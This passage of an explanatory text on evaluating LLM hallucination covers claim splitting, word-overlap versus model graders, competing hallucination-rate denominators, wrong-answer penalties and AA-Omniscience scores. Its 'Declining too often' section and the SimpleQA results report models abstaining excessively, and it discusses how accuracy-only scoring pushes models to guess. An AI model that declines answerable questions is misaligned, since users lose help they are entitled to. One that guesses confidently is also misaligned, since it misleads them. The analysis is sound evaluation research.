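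The rate also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. Suppose a model writes this about an invented person: "Ada Holm was a Norwegian chemist and mountaineer. She was born in Bergen on 4 May 1931 and taught at the University of Oslo." A coarse split gives three claims, covering who she was, when and where she was born, and where she taught. A fine split gives seven, covering her nationality, chemistry, mountaineering, birthplace, birthday, birth year and teaching post.

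| Split | False claims if only "4 May" is wrong | False claims if the place, day and year of birth are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Fine | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

Splitting answers into smaller claims can lower or raise the measured hallucination rate. A coarse split would rate a model that got only the day of birth wrong the same as one that got all three birth details wrong.

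Belikova and Rykov point out that an evaluator chooses not only the size of the claims but also which statements count as checkable and how much context each claim carries. For example, "She was an inspiring teacher" is hard to verify, and counting it as true would lower the rate. They conclude that scores from different ways of splitting answers into claims are not interchangeable, even when the method of checking each claim is similar.

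Annotators who mark the false words directly, instead of listing claims, can still disagree about how much text to mark. One may mark only "4 May" and another the whole phrase "born in Bergen on 4 May 1931". Belikova and Rykov examined 6,280 pairs of differing annotations in Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that uses this format. In 22.3% of the pairs, the annotators had marked the same places, but one had consistently marked longer stretches of text.

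Long answers also complicate tests for confabulation. If GPT-4 writes a biography twice, the second version may cover the person's career instead of their family, but this does not mean the model is unsure of either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 turn each claim into six questions, generated three new answers to each question, and compared them with the original claim.

Scoring answers by their share of false claims rewards vagueness. A model that writes only "Ada Holm was a Norwegian scientist" has a hallucination rate of zero but tells the reader very little. Evaluators who score paragraphs should report the average number of true claims per answer alongside the hallucination rate, publish the instructions for splitting answers into claims, and use the same splitter for every model.

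## Grading answers as right or wrong

LLaMA 2 replied "Fado is the national music of Portugal" when asked the fado question again. The benchmark stores only the word "Portugal", so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether the sentence is correct. The rule can compare words or have a language model compare meanings. Rules that compare words reject many correct sentences, which raises the measured hallucination rate and can make a poor detector look good.

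### One correct reply under five graders

| Grader | What it checks | Result for the fado sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reply is the same as the reference answer | Wrong |
| Contains | The reference answer appears somewhere in the reply | Right |
| Token F1, cut-off 0.5 | How many words the two share | 0.29, so wrong |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | How many words the two share in the same order | 0.25, so wrong |
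| Model grader | Whether the two mean the same | Right, unless the grader errs |

Token F1 usually follows SQuAD's normalisation, which converts text to lowercase and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". That leaves six words in the reply. One of the six is in the reference answer, so precision is 1/6. The reply includes the whole reference answer, so recall is 1. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 2/7, or about 0.29.

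ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Here that sequence is the single word "Portugal", so recall is 1. Precision is 1/7 because ROUGE-L counts "the" as one of the answer's seven words, and F1 is 0.25.

When the reference answer is one word, a correct reply of *n* words scores 2/(*n* + 1) on either measure, so any reply of six or more words scores below 0.3, even if it is correct.

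Like token F1, ROUGE-L can accept wrong answers. If the reference answer is "24 episodes" and the model replies "23 episodes", ROUGE-L is 0.5 and the wrong number passes. The "contains" rule would accept "Fado comes from Spain, not Portugal" because the reply includes the reference answer, "Portugal".

### ROUGE-L compared with human grades

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much the choice of grader affects the results. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, all closed-book, and told the models to answer as briefly as possible. They ran each test with and without five sample questions and short answers in the prompt. They graded the replies with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and with GPT-4o mini, which had the reference answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

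| Questions | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, model grader | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, no samples | 24.2 | 43.2 | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| NQ-Open, five samples | 28.1 | 29.2 | 20.9 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD, no samples | 20.2 | 25.0 | 5.8 | 25.3 |
| SQuAD, five samples | 22.0 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA, no samples | 58.8 | 71.1 | 29.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA, five samples | 63.7 | 69.4 | 53.8 | 69.7 |

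Mistral's hallucination rate on NQ-Open without samples, defined here as the share of all questions it doesn't answer correctly, is 92.2% under ROUGE-L and 61.0% under the model grader. Llama scores better than Mistral in all six comparisons under ROUGE-L, but Mistral scores better in four of them under the model grader, two by only 0.3 points.

The sample answers nearly tripled Mistral's ROUGE-L accuracy on NQ-Open, but its accuracy under the model grader fell slightly. The ROUGE-L gain probably came from shorter replies, which Mistral learned to write from the samples, rather than from greater knowledge.

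Three people graded 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to check which grader was more accurate. In the table, precision is the share of answers the grader marked wrong that people also judged wrong. Recall is the share of answers people judged wrong that the grader also marked wrong.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

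The abstract and the table both show that ROUGE has low precision, although one passage in the paper describes its precision as high. If "agreement" means Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the published figures fit a set of counts in which people judged 70 answers wrong and 130 right. In those counts, each grader caught 67 of the 70 wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the 130 right ones, while GPT-4o mini rejected 24.

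The researchers deliberately included answers on which the two graders disagreed, so these figures are not typical error rates. The sample overrepresents ROUGE-L's failures, and GPT-4o mini's 24 false rejections out of 130 may not reflect its usual performance.

### How the grader changes a detector's score

A detector's AUROC depends on which answers the grader labels right and wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* calculated AUROC under both graders for six detectors and for three measures that use only the length of the replies. The table shows the results for NQ-Open without sample answers. Perplexity reflects how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal states.

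| Method | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, model grader | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
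| Length of one reply | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Mean length of ten replies | 0.825 | 0.654 | 0.890 | 0.643 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.711 | 0.644 | 0.516 | 0.512 |

Perplexity on Mistral's answers fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of about 31%. The paper reports a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score instead of the starting score.

Under ROUGE-L, the length of a single reply scored higher than every detector for both models. Under the model grader, semantic entropy scored highest for both. Switching from ROUGE-L to the model grader lowered semantic entropy's average over the three question sets from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and raised it slightly for Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored higher under the model grader, so ROUGE-L does not inflate every detector's score.

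The paper attributes its 0.3 cut-off to Farquhar and colleagues, but GPT-4 graded the answers behind their semantic entropy score of 0.790. The criticism of ROUGE-L therefore does not apply to that result.

### Why reply length distorts the comparison

ROUGE-L tends to mark long replies as wrong, and several detectors tend to give long replies low confidence. When a correct reply is both marked wrong and given low confidence, the evaluator counts the detector's false alarm as a success.

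A grader that is biased against long replies can make a useless error detector look accurate. Suppose a model writes 50 short and 50 long replies, and 30 in each group are right. A detector that flags every long reply as wrong has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If the grader marks the short replies correctly but rejects every long one, it labels 30 short replies right, and 20 short and 50 long ones wrong. The same detector then has an AUROC of 0.86 on the same replies.

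The scores of several existing hallucination detectors correlate with reply length. The correlation for Eigenscore was 0.83 with Llama and 0.89 with Mistral, and for semantic entropy it was 0.44 and 0.63.

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's replies, which made them longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. Four repetitions also raised it from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The detector was probably perplexity, since two of the three starting values match those reported for it. Repetition affects the labels because it lowers precision. "It is from Portugal" has a ROUGE-L of 0.4 and passes, but when repeated once it scores 0.22 and fails.

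Even under the model grader, wrong answers tended to be longer, so length is still a modest sign of error. With five sample answers in the prompt, the mean length of Mistral's replies had an average AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732 and above Eigenscore's 0.694. A new detector should therefore have to outperform a simple word count when answers are graded by a method that does not penalise length.

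Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found the same bias in a larger comparison of seven graders, four question sets, four models and eight confidence methods. They also proved more generally that the ranking of methods is biased when a grader's errors and a confidence score both depend on the same thing, such as answer length. Adding more questions will not remove this bias. Errors unrelated to the score make AUROC noisier and may pull it towards 0.5, but they do not favour any method.

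In their experiments, measures of length did well against real confidence methods when graders compared words, but ranked last when models did the grading. Four people also graded each of 450 answers. Model graders agreed with them most closely, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that uses only recall and requires the whole reference answer to appear. That version would accept the fado sentence, but a model could also be marked correct by listing several countries. Results from ordinary ROUGE-L depended heavily on the cut-off score for counting an answer as correct. Earlier studies had used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0, and the best value varied between question sets.

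A bias towards rejecting correct answers can also affect decisions about when a model should answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, graded 141 short answers by exact match, which rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. They used exact match on other answers to choose rules for adjusting the models' stated confidence. If a system gave only answers with at least 80% confidence, the chosen rules would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. A repeat with new questions found an effect in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

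Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that deliberately imperfect labels make detectors perform worse. They released a benchmark with three additional sets of such labels, so developers can test in advance how well a detector performs with them.

### The case against model graders

Model graders also make mistakes. Feng and colleagues compared the grades from several graders with human grades on 384 answers to NQ and TriviaQA questions. All the model graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some graders give partial credit, so the table shows the average credit each grader gave to wrong answers and withheld from correct ones. For a grader that only marks answers right or wrong, these averages are its two error rates.

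| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Token F1, without a cut-off | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Contains | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Model grader, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Model grader, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The model that graded answers as right or wrong rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. Incomplete reference answers probably caused most of these errors. The people in this study looked up the facts themselves, while the model had only the reference answers.

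FactForm, the researchers' grader, accepts a reply that matches the reference answer, and otherwise checks it against a note based on Wikipedia. It writes the note from the question alone, so a false reply can't influence which facts it finds. FactForm rejected fewer than half as many correct answers as the right-or-wrong grader, but it accepted more wrong ones and cost about four times as much.

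Some model graders are too lenient. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo marked wrong 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. One vague answer listed "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" among the Tudor monarchs without their numbers. Some weaker graders accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question.

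Those models are old, but model graders are still lenient. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two model graders both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Leniency may matter most for strong models, whose errors are often plausible.

The two graders in *CulturalRiddles* must also have shared many of their errors. If they had erred independently and equally often, each would have had to accept 30% of Gemini's wrong answers for both to accept the same 9%. A second grader therefore adds less protection than it seems to. Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), which averages the verdicts of several model graders. Averaging reduces random errors, but a correct answer is still marked wrong if every grader rejects it because the reference list omits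 it.

Sometimes a grader ignores the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and told model graders to mark replies against them. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half the replies matched the false reference, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

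A grader that overrules a faulty reference answer may judge correctly whether a response is true, but the benchmark's scores then depend on the grader's own knowledge. Overruling would also ruin a test that uses altered passages, because the expected answers are deliberately false.

The wording of the grader's prompt affected this problem. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points on the science questions. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Reasoning helped slightly when the false references were more plausible, so an evaluator can't assume that a prompt that improves grading on one question set will do so on another.

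Leaving out the reference answer would avoid such conflicts but make grading much less accurate. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.645 with neither the reference nor background information. References work best when a question has only one acceptable answer. For summaries, where many texts are acceptable, there were signs that a reference led the grader to reject correct sentences.

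### Checking a grader against people

The usual defence of model graders is that evaluators can measure their errors on a sample that people have graded. Santilli and colleagues recommend doing this for every new task or question set. A sound check has five steps:

1. Fix the grader's model version and prompt, and grade all the replies before anyone sees the human grades.
2. Draw a random sample of replies from every model under comparison. Feng and colleagues also included all 167 replies on which their graders disagreed. They then drew 233 of the other 831 at random and counted each of these about 3.6 times, so that the difficult cases did not distort the totals.
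3. Have two people grade each reply independently, without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third settle their disagreements. Decide beforehand whether they should judge agreement with the reference answer or look up the facts.
4. Count the grader's two kinds of error separately. Its sensitivity is the share of correct replies it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong replies it rejects.
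5. Use these two rates to correct the model's score, and report a margin of error that covers both the test and the human sample.

It matters to count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately because a grader can agree with people on most answers and still give a misleading score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, a model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Because most of its errors were rejections, the model grader marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, while human graders marked 28.0% wrong.

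Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the share of replies that the grader accepted, *p*, with a formula from medical testing:

(*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The legal grader had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 96.8%. If it accepted 70% of another model's answers, the corrected accuracy would be about 82%. With 400 test questions and a human-graded sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. A sample of 160 right and 40 wrong answers would reduce it to about 8, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often this grader rejects correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest finding the best split with a small pilot of perhaps ten answers of each kind.

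Grading errors can lower one model's score and raise another's, depending on how accurate each model is. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones would give a model with 95% accuracy a score of 87%, and a model with 50% accuracy a score of 60%. The measured gap between the two models would be 27 points instead of 45.

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for the model whose answers humans checked and the model being scored. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption using the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Gemma 4 31B graded mathematics answers, the value was 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. In biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B and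 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gap in biology was similar when Mistral Large was the grader.

Dividing by 0.18 magnifies any error in the estimates more than fivefold. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An evaluator who can get 200 human grades and wants to compare two models should therefore have people grade 100 replies from each. If the grader is much less accurate on one model's replies, people may have to grade more of that model's replies, or the evaluator may need a better grader.

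## Counting wrong answers and refusals

After a grader sorts the replies, the evaluator turns the counts of right, wrong and declined answers into a score. Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question test. A cautious model gets 450 right and 50 wrong, and declines the other 500. A bold model gets 900 right and 90 wrong, and declines 10. Researchers calculate three hallucination rates from results like these, each dividing the wrong answers by a different number.

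| Wrong answers as a share of | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 50 / 1,000 = 5% | 90 / 1,000 = 9% |
| Attempted questions | 50 / 500 = 10% | 90 / 990 = 9.1% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 50 / 550 = 9.1% | 90 / 100 = 90% |

The cautious model has the lower rate in the first and third rows, and the bold model has the lower rate in the second.

The operator of a service can use wrong answers as a share of all questions to estimate how many false answers to expect per thousand queries. A user can use wrong answers as a share of attempted questions to judge how far to trust an answer the model gives. The third rate leaves out right answers and measures how often the model states something false when it fails to answer correctly. The bold model failed on only 100 questions, but it gave a false answer to 90 of them.

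The third rate can rise when a model improves, because its denominator excludes right answers. If the bold model learned the answers to the ten questions it now declines, it would have 910 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and its third rate would rise from 90% to 100%. The other two rates would stay at about 9%.

One advantage of the third rate is that easy questions do not affect it. If the evaluator added 1,000 questions that both models answer correctly, the share of all questions answered wrongly would halve for both. The share of attempted questions answered wrongly would fall to 3.3% for the cautious model and 4.5% for the bold one, reversing their order. The third rate would stay at 9.1% and 90%.

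### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and an abstention the same. Kalai and colleagues argue that this pushes developers towards models that guess. A right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, so a best guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none. Some possible reply must be correct, so *p* is always above zero and the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

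The argument holds even when a guess is very unlikely to be right. A model that picks a random date for each of 1,000 birthdays it never learned should get about 3 right and 997 wrong. On an accuracy leaderboard, it would rank above an otherwise identical model that replied "I don't know" to all 1,000. The argument fails only where the benchmark counts abstaining as correct, as SQuAD 2.0 does for its unanswerable questions.

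To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in their 2025 preprint. Nine gave no credit for abstaining:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which use multiple choice or compare the reply with a stored answer
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH, which contain mathematics problems
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of a text
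- SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic fields

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

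Kalai and colleagues picked these ten for their prominence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. One of the four leaderboards belongs to HELM, a collection of hundreds of tests, and some of the HELM tests missing from that leaderboard accept "I don't know". Tests like IFEval, which mostly checks details such as whether a text contains commas, also probably put less pressure on models to invent facts.

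Kalai and colleagues make a claim about causes that goes further than the survey. In a summary for OpenAI, where most of them worked, they accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but argue that evaluations set the wrong incentives. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a score that favours guessing should gradually favour models that guess. This is plausible, but neither version of the paper compares models trained under different scoring rules.

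### Deriving a penalty for wrong answers

An evaluator can make abstention worthwhile by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A guess with a probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). That fraction is the answering threshold, *t*, and a model that wants the highest score should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. An evaluator who starts from the threshold can solve for the penalty:

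*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The table shows the penalty for four thresholds and the points each model in the example would earn if its replies stayed the same.

| Threshold | Penalty | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 810 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 300 | 630 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 90 |

The preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct is above two-thirds.

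The bold model scores higher at all four penalties, although 90% of its failures were false answers. Its score falls to zero at a penalty of 10, where the cautious model's score is already negative. At higher penalties, both models score worse than one that declines every question. The bold model's advantage comes from knowledge, since it gives twice as many right answers. The more useful of two models can therefore have a high rate of false answers among its failures.

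Giving partial credit for abstention has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention *t* points and a wrong answer 0, the model should again answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. With 75% credit for abstaining, for example, it should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they find it easier to understand.

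### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Exam candidates normally know the rule, but evaluators have usually applied penalties to a model's replies afterwards without telling the model, so it has to answer without knowing whether a wrong guess will lose points. The main proposal of Kalai and colleagues is an "open rubric", in which each question states how the evaluator will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

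An experiment on SimpleQA tested how stating the scoring rule affected two OpenAI models. In the first run, the prompt gave no rule. In the second, it said that only right answers would earn credit and told the model to make its best guess. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the first three.

| Share of | GPT-5-mini, no rule | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, no rule | o4-mini, told to guess |
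|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: right | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| All questions: wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| All questions: declined | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Attempted questions: wrong | 57% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Questions not answered correctly: wrong | 25% | 98% | 97% | 99% |

When the prompt gave no rule about guessing, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its hallucination rate among questions it did not answer correctly rose from 25% to 98%, even though the model and the questions were the same. Evaluators comparing hallucination rates from two studies should therefore check each prompt's instructions about guessing.

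A second experiment tested four stronger models on the same questions. Its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, no rule | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
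| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

When the prompt gave no rule, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 30% of the questions wrong and declined about 33%, while GPT-5 declined about 7% (figures calculated by subtraction). Telling the models to guess narrowed the accuracy gap between them from 12 points to 4, so most of the original gap came from differences in how often the models answered.

Kalai and colleagues also asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Their method had the model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rule, the method lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points but raised the net score by 7 to 23 points, so a developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

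When the penalty was zero, the prompt told the model never to decline, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the method of declining inconsistent answers with one that picks the better of the two answers. The gain of 1 or 2 points in accuracy therefore comes from a different technique, and it does not show that a model can decline inconsistent answers without lowering its score on an accuracy leaderboard.

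### Do models follow a stated penalty?

A stated penalty only works if the model adjusts to it. The four models in the experiment abstained more often as the threshold rose, with one exception, but they did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the model's attempted answers were right, because it takes nine right answers to offset one wrong one. At a penalty of 3, it means fewer than 75%. Since the models did abstain more, the likelier problem is that they overestimated their chances of being right. An evaluator can investigate this by asking for a numerical confidence with each answer.

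The preprint calls the desired behaviour "behavioral calibration". The model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and declines otherwise, without stating a probability. The evaluator runs the same questions at several thresholds and checks how the shares of right and wrong answers change. This avoids having to interpret phrases such as "I would guess", but each added threshold requires another run of all the questions.

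### Who decides how much an error costs?

A threshold of 0.75 may suit one use and not another. An invented meaning for an acronym does little damage, but an invented weight limit for a lift could lead to an injury. Kalai and colleagues accept in the preprint that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest that an evaluator could choose them at random. They argue that a stated threshold is the same for every model and that one model can be the best at all thresholds. If the threshold is unstated, a model that guesses often will do well under a small penalty and badly under a large one, and no imperfect model can suit every user.

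This is a good defence of open rubrics as a fair test, but it does not show that the results predict how models behave in ordinary use. The later version in *Nature* acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might follow the rule when a benchmark states it and still guess when a customer asks a question without it. To measure a model's default behaviour, an evaluator has to ask the questions without a rule and then apply a penalty for wrong answers that suits the use. If evaluators cannot agree on the penalty, reporting the score at several values will at least show whether the ranking depends on it.

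### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* scores false answers and abstentions separately. It began with 6,000 questions, which its developers derived from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer them without a search engine or other tools.

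Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the current model grader. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, which include partial answers and abstentions. Its net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, and ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

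In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 69%, because that rate divides the 22% by the 32% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Reading the 69% as a share of all questions would overstate the model's wrong answers by a factor of about three.

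Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *a* is its accuracy and *w* is the percentage of questions it got wrong, then *a* − *w* = 54 and *w* = 0.11 × (100 − *a*). It therefore got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. The table compares the two models and does not count partial answers as attempted questions.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
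|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Gemini has the lower wrong-answer rate with every denominator, but Fable gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions, along with about 17 more wrong ones. The two models would score the same if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost about 0.54, so Fable is the better choice only for someone who minds a wrong answer at most about half as much as they value a right one.

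Even professional AI writers can confuse the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It answered 88% of those wrongly, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting that from the 54% accuracy gives roughly the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

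Artificial Analysis includes the test in its Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call for widely read rankings to give credit for abstention. Oddly, though, the choice of denominator for the hallucination rate means that a model can lose points by learning new answers. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 5% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its accuracy would rise to 73% and its hallucination rate to 81%, and its contribution to the Index would fall from about 8.4 points to 8.2. In practice, a model that learned new facts would probably also correct some of its errors, which would raise the contribution.

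### How version 1.1 changed the scores

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and revised existing ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on the new version. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the change of questions and warns against comparing scores across versions.

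Removing easy questions lowers a model's accuracy and net score, but it does not change the hallucination rate if the model answered all of them correctly. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and declines 200. If the evaluator removes 200 of the questions the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25, while its hallucination rate stays at 50%. A change in a model's hallucination rate between the versions must therefore come mostly from the other edits.

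The top scores on the first version rose considerably over time. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero at its launch. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5 later reached a net score of 43 on the same version, with an accuracy of 65%, according to Artificial Analysis. It answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, as did Fable 5.1 on the newer version. A small part of the rise may come from grading. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience and several other tests in August 2026, scores on the Intelligence Index rose slightly because the grading had become more reliable.

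Artificial Analysis publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 came out, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points. Models had had little chance to train on the newly published questions, so the close match mainly shows that the two sets are about equally hard. If models later do better on the public questions than on the private ones, that will be a sign of contamination.

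### Declining too often

Penalising wrong answers can make a useless model look reliable. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It declined or only partly answered almost every question it did not get right. A model of that size probably knows few of the answers, so its hallucination rate is uninformative without its accuracy. The net score reduces this problem because a model that declines every question scores only zero, but zero is still higher than the negative scores many models had when the test was new.

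It is harder to tell justified abstentions from excessive ones. The evaluator can ask the declined questions again and tell the model to guess. In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5-mini attempted an additional 61.7% of the questions when it had to guess, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the new guesses were right. Most of its abstentions were therefore sensible for users who prefer no answer to a false one.

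For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives about 27%, assuming it attempted nearly all the questions it had declined before. With an answering threshold of 50%, declining them was still reasonable on average. With a threshold of 20%, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.25, the model was too cautious. The average could also hide some questions that the model was very likely to get right and should have answered.

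This check does not work for harmful requests, which a model may decline even when it knows the answer. An evaluator who tests medical or chemical questions should count such refusals separately, because they do not measure how well the model recognises gaps in its knowledge.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a reference answer, so whether a model should decline depends on what that model has learned. Other questions call for an abstention, or at least a correction, from every model. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues collected such questions in AbstentionBench (2025), which draws on 20 existing datasets. They include five kinds:

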